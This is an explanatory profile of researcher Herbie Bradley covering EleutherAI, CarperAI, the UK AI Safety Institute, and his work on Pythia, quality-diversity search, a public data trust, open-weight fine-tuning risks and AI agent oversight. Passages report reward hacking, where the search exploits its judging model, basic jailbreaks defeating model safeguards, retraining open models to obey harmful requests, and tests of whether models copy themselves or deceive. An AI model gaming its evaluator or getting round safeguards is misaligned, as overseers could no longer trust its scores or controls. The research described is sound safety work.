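# Herbie Bradley: work on open language models, at the UK AI Safety Institute and in AI policy

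## Who is Herbie Bradley, and what posts has he held?

Herbie Bradley is a machine-learning researcher and AI policy adviser. In 2022 and 2023 he worked at EleutherAI, a group of mostly unpaid researchers who built language models in public over the internet, and at CarperAI, a laboratory that grew out of it. From summer 2023 until October 2024 he worked for the UK government, first in its Frontier AI Taskforce and then in the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which replaced the Taskforce and tests advanced AI models. He has since worked as an independent adviser.

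Bradley has worked on two efforts that began from a similar worry that only the companies building the most capable models would be able to examine them. EleutherAI's volunteers built comparable models and gave them away, while the UK government hired researchers and asked the companies for access.

Most of Bradley's work concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then write, answer questions and produce code. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run or change the model on their own machines. People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and governments and companies use evaluations to judge a model's risks.

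### Early research and the doctorate

On his homepage, Bradley lists two lines of research from before his time at EleutherAI, without dates. He first worked on synthetic data, which a model generates rather than people collecting it from the world, for generative adversarial networks. These are image generators in which one network makes pictures and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. He then moved to climate science and the emulation of physical simulations.

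The University of Cambridge's *Climate and air quality*, an undated list of doctoral students, lists Bradley in the Department of Chemistry, with a project on emulating chemical mechanisms in climate models. A climate model has to calculate repeatedly how gases in the atmosphere react with one another across the globe, which takes a great deal of computing. An emulator is a model that learns to approximate those calculations with less computing.

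Bradley himself says his doctorate is in Cambridge's Department of Engineering, and he gives a quite different subject, which is how to make the synthetic data that language models produce more diverse and of higher quality. He also mentions an interest in open-endedness, the study of systems that keep producing new things without a fixed goal. He most likely changed department and topic as his interests moved to language models, although he does not describe the change.

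In April 2026 his homepage still listed him as a final-year doctoral student. He may have written that earlier, since the latest conference paper he lists there is from 2025. It is unclear whether he has since finished the doctorate.

### EleutherAI and CarperAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI as a Discord server in July 2020. By EleutherAI's own account, the people who joined wanted to replicate OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in the open. Over the next two years the group released GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. GPT-NeoX-20B has 20 billion parameters and was for a time the largest open-source language model in the world. The group also published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and the Evaluation Harness, a toolkit for running many standard tests on language models.

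Bradley co-wrote a workshop paper on how EleutherAI's research worked in practice, *EleutherAI: Going Beyond "Open Science" to "Science in the Open"* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). It focuses more on the research process than on the finished models. Many laboratories publish a model or dataset once it is ready, but EleutherAI also held its planning and daily technical discussions in public, so a stranger could follow a project from the first suggestion. Bradley is the second of five authors, with EleutherAI and Cambridge as his affiliations. The paper does not specify who wrote which parts.

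The group had no formal membership. Anyone could join the server and read every channel except a few for administration and moderation. A project started when somebody had a research question or wanted a model that did not yet exist. That person often ran the first experiments alone, then recruited volunteers from the chat and, once the plan was clear, asked for a share of the group's computing power, some of which came from donors such as the cloud company CoreWeave. Larger projects might get their own channel, where anyone could follow the work, and people who dropped in out of curiosity sometimes helped.

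Phang and colleagues credit this openness with much of the group's success. Nearly all discussion took place in writing, so newcomers could search old conversations to see how research gets done, and people on opposite sides of the world could work on the same project. Discord's light-hearted tone made researchers more willing to share half-tested ideas and negative results. Members also moved quickly from discussion to experiments. For example, the developers of VQGAN-CLIP, a program that makes images from text descriptions, shared a working version, and community members then produced many improved variants. Phang and colleagues also saw people with no research background and little knowledge of computer science become core contributors, or lead projects, within weeks.

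All of this comes from insiders, who call the last point anecdotal. They had no closed laboratory of similar size to compare themselves with. Some of the success may have come from timing, because almost nobody else was releasing large models then.

Phang and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of EleutherAI's open approach. Volunteers lost interest or delivered late. Other groups could take an idea from the chat and publish it first without giving credit. EleutherAI's members tried to correct the record by citing their own tweets and writing up findings on their blog, but this did not always help, and they decided to accept the loss. They also had no good way to stop dangerous information from spreading. They could think carefully before releasing a major model, but they could not vet every conversation on an open server, so they relied on community norms. Phang and colleagues wrote that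 AI systems might contribute to catastrophic or even existential risks, and EleutherAI ran reading groups on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Bradley was therefore around people concerned about such risks before he went into government.

EleutherAI relied on volunteers until early 2023, when it became a non-profit research institute. In a retrospective, it explained that most contributors could not keep up research alongside a forty-hour working week, and that over twenty regulars were now doing research full-time. Its Discord server stayed open to everyone.

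CarperAI came out of the same community in 2022. Louis Castricato, another of the 2022 paper's five authors, founded it. Accounts differ on how separate it was from EleutherAI. Phang and colleagues describe it as a laboratory within EleutherAI, and CarperAI called EleutherAI its parent organisation, but EleutherAI later counted Castricato among the people who had left to start their own organisations.

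The laboratory mainly studied reinforcement learning from human feedback. After its initial training, a language model is hard to use and often produces false or offensive text. Developers can improve it by asking people to judge its answers to many instructions, then adjusting its parameters towards the kind of answer people prefer. According to CarperAI, OpenAI had found that people preferred the output of models trained this way to that of models a hundred times larger without the extra training. The companies with such models offered them only through their own interfaces, or not at all.

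CarperAI therefore released trlX, software for applying the method to models with billions of parameters. A week later it announced a plan to train and publish an open model of this kind with EleutherAI, Scale AI, Hugging Face and other partners. Will McKeon-White, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* that open release would bring in more testers, but that such projects also need oversight to keep bad actors from misusing the models.

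Bradley writes that at CarperAI he supervised a team of volunteers who designed and built OpenELM, a tool for producing varied synthetic data with language models. The Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge still has a profile of him from his time at EleutherAI, which lists his interests as language models, open-endedness and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

### The Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute

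The UK government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million of funding, as Computer Weekly reported. Ministers told Parliament that the money was to help the country adopt the next generation of safe AI. The emphasis then shifted towards danger, and on 7 September the government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risks from the most advanced systems.

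On the same day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report, written by its chair, Ian Hogarth. He argued that a model good at writing software could add to cybersecurity threats, and that one good at modelling biology could add to biological threats. He wrote that someone besides the developers had to test for this, because developers testing alone would be "marking their own homework".

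The government had almost nobody who could do the testing. When Hogarth arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a doctorate to join. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in the field. Hogarth (2023) reported that the total had reached 150 years by 30 October. Combined experience is a loose measure of growth, since one senior recruit can add as much as several junior ones. But the team clearly grew from almost nothing in the months around Bradley's arrival, and anyone who joined that summer was an early recruit.

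The Taskforce was in a hurry because the UK was hosting the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit opened with demonstrations by the Taskforce. Hogarth (2024) recounts in *AI Safety Institute* that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI poses significant risks. Nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The summit also commissioned an international report on the science of AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

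The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a successor to the Taskforce on 26 October, according to the responsible minister's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023). The AI Safety Institute opened on the second day of the summit. It put the Taskforce "on a permanent footing", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

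By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun to test models that companies had not yet released. Hogarth set out four areas of work:

- misuse, above all whether a model makes chemical, biological or cyber attacks easier;
- effects on individuals and society;
- autonomous systems, including whether a model can copy itself or deceive people;
- safeguards, meaning how well a model's protections hold up against attempts to get round them.

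In May, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gave the institute's first published results, from tests in April on models that were already public. The models could supply knowledge with both good and harmful uses in some fields but struggled in others. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its own rules, could defeat the safeguards. Hogarth added that the institute had also tested one frontier model before its release, but he did not name it or give the result. This was much less open than EleutherAI's habit of doing everything in public, but the institute did follow one practice familiar from open research by releasing Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use.

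Bradley does not appear in the first, third or fourth progress report, which is unremarkable because Hogarth mostly named directors, advisers and a few prominent recruits. The evidence for his duties is therefore his own account. He writes that he helped to build the team, advise on AI policy, organise the Bletchley summit and conduct research on evaluations for frontier AI. This is consistent with the Taskforce's activities when he says he joined, as it was then hiring and preparing for the summit. He does not say whom he helped to recruit, what he did for the summit, which evaluations he worked on or whether he paused his doctorate, as Rajkumar had.

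The Entrepreneurs Network's *The Codemakers*, an outside source, supports his account of working at the institute, introducing him in an interview as a "former member of the technical staff" there. AI companies give that title to researchers and engineers of very different seniority, so it is little guide to his rank. Bradley gives no title for the post on his homepage, and on his blog, in *About AI Pathways*, Bradley (2025) introduces himself as "an AI policy researcher". His own list of duties suggests that the job combined technical and policy work.

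Bradley left in October 2024, four months before the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, the name he now uses for it. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the change as a logical next step, and the government stressed that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth insisted that security had been its focus from the start. But Invezz's *Lockstep with US?* (2025) pointed out that the institute had also looked at the manipulation of public opinion and at social bias in AI systems. Hogarth's own list of February 2024 supports this, since it includes work on effects on society. The institute therefore had a somewhat wider brief when Bradley worked there than its new name suggests.

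In July 2026, the UK government announced another reorganisation, which would move responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office. Its *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* also provides for a new AI Taskforce to drive overall AI strategy. This is a different body from the taskforce Bradley joined in 2023.

### Independent work since October 2024

As of April 2026, Bradley described his work as advising governments, think tanks and early-stage start-ups on how to steer AI development and anticipate its effects. He does not name his clients, so it is hard to tell how much of his time this takes or what has come of it. He also writes a blog, AI Pathways, and has published *The Great Refactor* with the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. He has stayed involved in technical research too, helping to organise a workshop on synthetic data, the subject of his doctorate,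 at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

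## What did he help to build and discover as a machine-learning researcher?

Bradley did most of his technical research in 2022 and 2023, when he was at EleutherAI and CarperAI. He had a small part in Pythia, a set of models that EleutherAI built so that outsiders could study how training works. He had a much larger part in CarperAI's work on getting language models to produce text and code that is both varied and good.

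### Pythia

By early 2023 anyone could download quite a few language models, but mostly in finished form. Developers released few checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), so researchers usually couldn't tell when a model had learned a behaviour, or from which text. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) counted as few as two checkpoints per model in the OPT family and eight in BLOOM, two well-known open suites of the time.

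Pythia is a set of 16 language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), in the same order as the other models trained on that version of the Pile. The team saved 154 checkpoints, or copies, of each model, with one from before training began, ten from the first 512 steps and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. They also released a tool that reconstructs the exact training text used up to any given step.

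With this design, researchers can compare two models that differ in little except size, or follow one model through training to see when an ability appears. They can also load an old checkpoint, change the text that comes next, rerun the rest of the training and compare the result with the original model. If they instead compared two models trained on different datasets, they could not be sure which of the many differences mattered.

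Bradley worked on an experiment that rewound training in this way. The team took models of four sizes back to the point where 7% of training remained, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and finished the training. They also did this for the last 21% of the 1.4-billion-parameter model's training. According to the paper's list of contributions, Bradley carried out the analysis on WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes about jobs, and wrote parts of the case study. In one WinoBias question, a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the librarian. A model that always picks the stereotyped pronoun scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

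The score fell for models of every size, and the models lost little of their general language ability. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. A fall towards 0.5 is hard to interpret by itself, since a model that answered "her" every time would also score about 0.5 on a balanced set of jobs, but that cannot explain why the largest model went past 0.5. Bias also fell on a second test, CrowS-Pairs, but those scores varied so much during training that Biderman and colleagues left open whether the test was reliable.

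Another case study, run by Lintang Sutawika, shows more clearly why checkpoints are useful. It compares how well models multiply the numbers that are most common in their training text with how well they multiply the rarest ones. For the 12-billion-parameter model, given four worked examples, the gap in accuracy was 13.2 percentage points at step 13,000, 47.0 at step 65,000 and 75.6 at the end. For the 160-million-parameter model, it rose only from 2.8 to 8.6, because small models rarely got the answers right. The larger model had become good at multiplying familiar numbers but had not learned to multiply in general, and someone with only the finished model could not have seen the gap grow. In the last case study, the team found that a passage's position in training hardly affects whether a model memorises it, so developers cannot protect sensitive text by moving it to the start or the end.

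Bradley was one of Pythia's thirteen authors and did one analysis for it. Around the same time, he joined two other large collaborations, both listed on his Hugging Face profile. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) surveys unsolved problems with language models and what people use them for. *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023) is a simulated game world in which researchers can train many AI agents together on a wide range of tasks.

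### Evolving programs and text

Language models tend to repeat themselves. If someone asks for a hundred short stories, many will be variations on a few plots. Bradley's main research addresses this with evolutionary search, a technique much older than language models. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, alters some, scores the results, keeps the best and repeats the process.

Altering code or prose was always the hard step, because a random change to a computer program usually breaks it. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues used a language model trained on code to make the changes. Because such a model is trained on so much human-written code, the changes it suggests tend to make sense.

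OpenELM, the library that Bradley's volunteers built at CarperAI, began as an open version of this approach. (Apple later used the same name for an unrelated family of language models.) Bradley is first in the library's list of authors, which also includes Lehman. According to CarperAI's *OpenELM* page, users can run an open model on their own machine or pay for a closed one. They then choose whether the model creates variations by following an instruction, making the kind of edit programmers make, or combining several existing examples. The search runs a lot of code that nobody has read, so the team added a sandbox to isolate that code from the rest of the computer.

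OpenELM's main search algorithms use quality-diversity search, which looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. The standard algorithm of this kind is MAP-Elites. In one of the library's test environments, the language model writes Python programs that each describe a simple robot, and a simulation measures how far the robot travels. MAP-Elites sorts the robots into categories by height, width and mass, and keeps the one that travels furthest in each category. A short, wide robot is therefore compared only with similar robots, and can be kept even if tall ones travel further.

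*Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023), on which Bradley was the third of seven authors, covers the last of the three ways of varying solutions. The method uses a language model's tendency to continue patterns. The researchers listed a few existing solutions, the parents, in a prompt, with no instruction to change them. The model continued the list, and its new entries became the children. The method needs no special training and only a few lines of code.

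Meyerson and colleagues first tried the method on strings of ones and zeros, using Pythia models. Three parents were enough to produce new, valid strings reliably, and larger models did better. The method evolved a string of all ones in 16 of 20 runs, while a conventional genetic algorithm, which is well suited to this kind of problem, succeeded in all 20. The method's advantage was that they could use it almost unchanged on equations, sentences, prompts for image generators and robot programs. They ran the robot programs on OpenELM, and about 30% of those from their largest model worked.

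One of the sentence experiments ran into a problem that came back in Bradley's next paper. The goal was to make a gloomy Homer Simpson quotation more cheerful, with a second model scoring how positive each new sentence was. Among sentences very different from the original, the search often settled on ones that scored well but were useless. They were unrelated to the quotation and repeatedly called the reader the best thing that had ever happened to the speaker.

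### Quality-diversity through AI feedback

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) had a language model judge whether a story was good and whether it was closer to horror or romance, because no simple formula can measure either. They called the method QDAIF, and the ICLR conference published the paper in 2024. Bradley, the first of ten authors, built the base library and the setup for the poetry experiments, and was one of four people who wrote the text. Andrew Dai ran the experiments on opinion pieces and stories.

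In the opinion task, the texts are about eating vegetables and plant-based food, and the search sorts them by how positive they are. It keeps them in an archive of 20 bins, running from very negative to very positive, with room for one text in each. The search starts from three examples written by hand and then repeats four steps:

1. It picks texts from the archive and puts them in a prompt as parents.
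2. A language model with 13 billion parameters writes a new text.
3. A second model answers two questions about it: whether it is a good text on the topic, yes or no, and whether it is positive or negative. The search uses the probabilities of the possible answers, so it gets a number and not just a word. The first number gives the quality, and the second decides the bin.
4. If the bin is empty, or the new text has a higher quality score than the one already there, the new text goes in. Otherwise the search discards it.

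The judging model's probabilities cluster near both ends of the scale, so the team made the bins there narrower to match what people would see as a change in tone.

They measured the whole archive by its QD score, the sum of the quality scores of its texts, with an empty bin counting as zero. Each text can score at most 1, so an archive of 20 bins can score at most 20.

Suppose there were only three bins, with made-up scores. The negative bin holds a text with a quality of 0.60, the neutral bin is empty and the positive bin holds a text with 0.80, for a total of 1.40. The model then writes a better complaint about vegetables, which scores 0.75 and replaces the old negative text, raising the total to 1.55. If the next text is neutral and scores only 0.50, it is still kept because its bin is empty, and the total reaches 2.05. A positive text with 0.70 would be thrown away, even though it scores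 higher than the neutral one.

The story task was to write short stories about a spy and a politician, which were sorted by genre (romance or horror), by ending (happy or tragic), or by both in a grid of 100 bins. Bradley, Dai and colleagues compared QDAIF with four simpler methods, running each five times for 2,000 rounds. QDAIF had a clearly higher QD score than all four on both opinions and stories.

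This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same model steered the search and calculated the score. The ratings from six people, all co-authors or colleagues, matter more. They rated each text from 1 to 5 and judged which kind it was, without knowing which method had produced it. The human QD score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the texts in a set are good across all the kinds that the raters found in it.

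| Method | Human QD score | Average quality (1 to 5) | Agreement between raters and model on kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.900 | 83% |
| Same three examples in every prompt | 0.767 | 4.133 | 80% |
| Same three examples, shuffled | 0.696 | 3.500 | 70% |
| Examples from the 100 best texts so far | 0.650 | 3.533 | 63% |
| Examples from all texts so far | 0.606 | 3.300 | 73% |

QDAIF came first by 0.005, which is effectively a tie, especially with only 15 texts per row. The method it tied with repeats the same prompt without any search, and people liked its texts better on average. The comparison may be a little unfair to QDAIF, because the raters saw only five texts from each archive, chosen from different parts of the scale, and so could not tell how well a method had filled the other bins. Even so, QDAIF's large advantage in the model's scores almost disappeared when people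 judged the texts.

Bradley set up the poetry experiments, which used GPT-4 to both write and judge the poems. The 25 bins covered every combination of five genres and five tones, and GPT-4 rated each poem from 1 to 10. After 200 rounds QDAIF scored 130, against 76 for asking for 200 poems and 99 for rewriting the same starting poem each time. It still left some bins empty, including some for limericks. Results improved when the team told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for in each rewrite, but asking for a new poem of a given genre and tone, with no evolution, worked about as well. If the user already knows which kinds of text they want and the model is capable enough, much of the benefit seems to come from asking for each kind by name. Evolution also lets a new poem carry over images from an earlier one, which a writer might value.

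### Can the search fool its own judge?

A search that runs for thousands of rounds will find whatever the judging model rewards, including texts it rewards by mistake. This is known as reward hacking, and Bradley, Dai and colleagues suspected that it was happening in their experiments. People generally gave higher ratings to texts that the model rated higher, but this pattern disappeared among texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. These are the texts that win their bins, so the model's ratings were least reliable for the texts that the search kept.

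When the search started without the hand-written examples, the average human rating fell from 3.9 to 2.2, and the team again suspected reward hacking. They also tried using larger models to write the stories. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, had the lowest QD score, but people rated its stories highest, at 4.03 compared with 3.43 for the smallest.

The model was better at sorting texts into categories than at rating them. It agreed with a human rater on a text's category 73% of the time, as often as two raters agreed with each other. When both raters chose the same non-neutral category, the model agreed with them 95% of the time.

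The team also showed that a cruder judge is easier to exploit. They replaced the model's answers with a measure of how close a text's meaning was to a short description of the task. The search then produced texts that more or less repeated the description, and the average human rating was 1.7, compared with 3.2 for the same search with a language model as judge. They proposed, but did not test, using several different models as judges, in the hope that they would make different mistakes, or training a judge to recognise texts written to exploit it.

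The method also accounts only for the kinds of variety that the user asks for. When the team sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many of the stories focused on the hero and had little interaction between the two characters.

### Synthetic data and later work

This research leads directly to Bradley's doctorate on synthetic data. A model trained on another model's repetitive text learns the same few patterns. *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback*, a blog post by Aleph Alpha, the German AI company where Dai worked, presents the method as a way to counter biases that models pick up from their training text. An archive with a bin for every kind of text at least shows which kinds are missing. The 2023 paper mentions training data as a possible use, but its experiments only produce the texts and do not show that a model would learn more from them.

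In 2025, Bradley and six others organised an ICLR workshop called *Will Synthetic Data Finally Solve the Data Access Problem?* The organisers explained on its site that models benefit from huge amounts of data, but some sources raise problems of privacy, copyright, fairness or safety, and synthetic data might replace those sources.

Other researchers have since tested the link to training. In *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) evolve a small set of numbers that steers a language model, whereas QDAIF evolves the text itself. They report a QD score 41% higher than QDAIF's across coding and creative writing. They also found that fine-tuning on their more varied output raised accuracy by 8.3%. The 2023 paper lacked this kind of evidence, but the new result is for a different method.

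Several projects use similar archives to produce practice problems for models. *SPARQ* (2025) applies ideas from quality-diversity search to reasoning problems and rates each problem by how often a model can solve it. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve problems that a model then trains on. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) evolves tasks together with a population of models. Using problems with checkable answers avoids much of the trouble that QDAIF had, because the search no longer depends on a model's ratings of writing quality.

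Bradley and his co-authors expected QDAIF to be easy to extend to images, but when Inch, Chaiyapattanaporn and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Evolve to Inspire*, the judging models could not sort images consistently or identify which ones were really new. Inch and colleagues switched to a numerical measure of how different the images were, and got twice as much variety as with QDAIF (an estimated 3.60 distinct images against 1.80). They did not check whether the images were as good.

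Another drawback is that QDAIF needs extra model calls to judge every new text. In *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations*, Farmer (2026) skipped the judging and asked a model for 100 themes and then ten recipes on each. The recipes covered 47% of the range of meanings he measured, compared with 35% when the model was given a list of its earlier titles and told not to repeat them. Farmer did not run QDAIF for comparison or measure the quality of the recipes, but his result fits what Bradley's team had seen with poems, where naming the kinds in advance produced much of the variety.

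## What do his papers say about governing and measuring AI?

Bradley co-wrote four papers on AI policy and on how to test models. The first appeared in March 2023, before he joined the government. The other three appeared between December 2023 and June 2024, while he worked there, but only the one on fine-tuning lists the AI Safety Institute among his affiliations. That paper has no note saying that its authors spoke only for themselves. Even so, all four are academic papers, and none sets out government policy.

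### A public trust for training data

Companies train language models largely on text that other people put on the internet. A writer who objects has almost no bargaining power, because leaving out one person's work makes little difference to the model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed that the public bargain together through a national data trust. Alan Chan was a researcher at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Nitarshan Rajkumar was at Cambridge and had not yet joined the government.

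In a trust, a board manages something on behalf of other people. The proposed trust would collect its own copy of the public internet and the ratings that paid workers give to models' answers. It might also take in user data that companies such as Google and Meta hold, either with users' consent or because the law required it. Commercial developers would then license their training data from the trust.

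In return, the trust would ask for a percentage of the revenue from each model. Some of that money could support artists whose work was used to train image generators, much as Canada passes the proceeds of a levy on cassettes and CDs to musicians. If AI replaced more human work, revenue and the fund would both grow. The trust could also require audits, and limits on how fast customers can use a model, to keep people from flooding the internet with poor machine-written text.

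All this depends on developers not copying the same web pages themselves. Chan and colleagues thought a ban on copying was unworkable and would hurt researchers and archivists. They suggested a law requiring the trust's permission for any commercial model trained on internet data. Failing that, they suggested a label like the Fair Trade mark for companies that joined voluntarily. The trust could also attract developers by offering well-documented data, less legal risk and the right to use material that isn't openly licensed.

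It would still have to check that developers kept their promises, and the paper goes through three checks in detail:

1. **Did the developer use the trust's data?** The trust would hide secret pairs of prompts and replies in the data. A model trained on it should give the secret reply to the matching prompt. However, a developer could pass this test by training on the trust's data and its own.
2. **Did it use anything else?** The developer would hand over checkpoints from training, with a record of the data used between them. The trust would rerun some stretches and see whether it got the same result. Rerunning everything would mean repeating the whole training, and nobody had a proven way to choose which stretches to check.
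3. **Is the model on sale the one that the trust checked?** The company hosting the model could compare its digital fingerprint with the trust's. If the developer used its own machines, the trust could compare the two models' answers to unusual prompts. If only the developer had the final weights, the trust could do very little.

The authors acknowledged these gaps and were unsure whether any method of hiding the secret pairs would meet all their requirements. They also considered a loophole in which a company gives its data to a non-profit, such as Bradley's own group EleutherAI, which then trains the model. They expected their checks to catch this if the company later used the model commercially.

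A more basic objection is that the trust would charge for something developers can mostly take for free, and a national trust has no power over developers abroad. Chan and colleagues gave open-source developers a low priority because they expected these developers to stay behind private companies for the foreseeable future. Open-source developers are still behind, but not by much, and Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models now come from China.

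Synthetic data, which Bradley researches, is another threat to the trust. If models can write good training data for each other, developers need the public's data less. The authors recognised this and concluded that a trust should start early, while it still had bargaining power. They also considered controlling computing power instead. Chips are physical, so a government can control them more easily than text, but the authors estimated that a national computing facility would cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

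### The risks of fine-tuning open-weight models

The second paper, *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023), looks at what people can do with a model once its developer has released the weights. Bradley was the third of four authors. Training a leading model from scratch is extremely expensive, but fine-tuning one costs far less, and researchers keep making it cheaper. One method cut the number of parameters adjusted in fine-tuning GPT-3 by a factor of about 10,000, with no apparent loss of quality.

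The first part of the argument concerns misuse. Cheaper fine-tuning could make attacks easier for small groups that already want to carry them out, for example with chemical weapons, by giving them a model that coaches them. It could also help governments defend against attacks, but Chan and colleagues thought it would help them less, because governments already have money for models and their main difficulties are finding out who was responsible and pursuing people across borders. Chan and colleagues therefore expected more groups to attempt attacks overall. They accepted that the models of 2023 did not seem useful for chemical attacks, so their argument was about later models.

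The second part concerns oversight. If many people can pool their computers to train a model, or merge models they have each fine-tuned, there will be more capable models and more developers, some of them anonymous. Somebody would need to test those models for dangerous abilities. Good tests were slow and expensive, and sometimes required outside experts, so even compulsory testing could miss serious risks.

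The paper argues that fine-tuning matters even if training from scratch also becomes cheap, because that would take years that society could use to prepare, for example by developing broad antiviral drugs. Its rough calculation assumes that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and that the cost of matching it halves every nine months. Reaching $1,000, a 100,000-fold drop, would then take nearly 17 halvings, or about 12 years. The nine-month figure comes from research on image recognition, so it may not hold for language models.

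Chan and colleagues did not call for an end to open release. They wrote that academics need to fine-tune models to study their flaws, that speakers of smaller languages can adapt models no company would adapt for them, and that wide access stops rich companies and states from gaining too much power. They wanted more research on models that resist harmful fine-tuning, on removing dangerous knowledge from models, and on safeguards that survive later changes. The works they cited in favour of openness included the 2022 paper on EleutherAI that Bradley co-wrote.

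The best answer to their argument came a few months later, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that only marginal risk should count, meaning the risk an open model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps. An assessor describes the threat, works out how large it is without open models, identifies existing defences, gives evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties.

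Chan and colleagues described a threat, discussed defences and acknowledged their uncertainty, but they did not measure the existing risk or the increase. Their conclusion is therefore plausible but unproven. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how large the added risk was for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends assessing a new open model's marginal risk by comparing it with existing tools, but warns that this does not establish how much harm the model could cause after release, since further fine-tuning can weaken its protections. The 2023 paper's main point is similar.

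### Where the open-weight debate stands now

In 2025, after Bradley had left government, EleutherAI and the UK institute tried one of the remedies that the 2023 paper pointed towards, keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for several models. These models withstood a far greater amount of hostile fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after training, although they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

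Open models are now close behind closed ones. In October 2026, closed models held the top eight places on the Artificial Analysis language model leaderboard, but open models trailed by a few months, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In July, the UK institute estimated the gap at four to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills, as Hedlin notes.

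Even with so small a gap, an open model can add risk, because people can use its abilities without the supervision that comes with a closed model. *Media Monitor* also reports that Anthropic screens requests to its closed models and can shut down users' accounts, whereas nobody can do this with a downloaded copy. It adds that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

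Few of the main participants want a general ban on open-weight models. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never called for one and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) makes a stronger case for open models, as a foundation for American AI that businesses can inspect and run themselves. The Chinese government also wants both openness and control, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, judged that it had not yet decided how to balance them.

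*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers decide how openly to release a model based on how safe they have shown it to be. The proposal would fit the 2023 paper's concerns fairly well, but it relies on good safety tests, which Chan and colleagues thought did not yet exist.

### Keeping track of AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps with limited supervision, for instance by planning a holiday and booking it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan, Ezell and colleagues, examines how people could know where such agents are being used, by whom and for what. Bradley was the sixth of its twelve authors and listed only Cambridge as his affiliation. He and his co-authors worried that agents could do a lot of damage before a person noticed, or could together cause harm that none would cause alone, as automated trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010.

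They discussed three ways to get this information. The first is an **agent identifier**, a label showing that an AI agent took an action and perhaps which agent it was. It could be a watermark on an image or a line of text attached to a request to a website. The identifier could come with an "agent card" listing the agent's user and developer, the tools it can use and its safety test results. If several people reported an agent running a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on its payments to its card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

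The second is **real-time monitoring**. Software checks what an agent does and flags or stops anything that breaks a clear rule, such as leaking private data or spending above a limit. A company could pause the agent until its user confirmed the action, as banks do with suspicious payments. This works without the company keeping a record of everything, which matters to business customers with secrets to protect.

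The third is **activity logs**, records of an agent's inputs and actions. They help investigators find the cause of an accident and can reveal harms that build up slowly. If a company used an agent to hire staff, for example, a bias might only become clear after years of decisions. Logs would then have to last longer than the agent.

These measures are easiest to apply when a company runs the agent for its users, because the company can already see the agent's inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can avoid that company, so Chan and colleagues looked at the businesses that rent out computing power. Running a very large number of agents takes a lot of computing power, so a provider might notice and ask the customer for proof of safeguards. Banks and other online services could also refuse agents that had no identifier.

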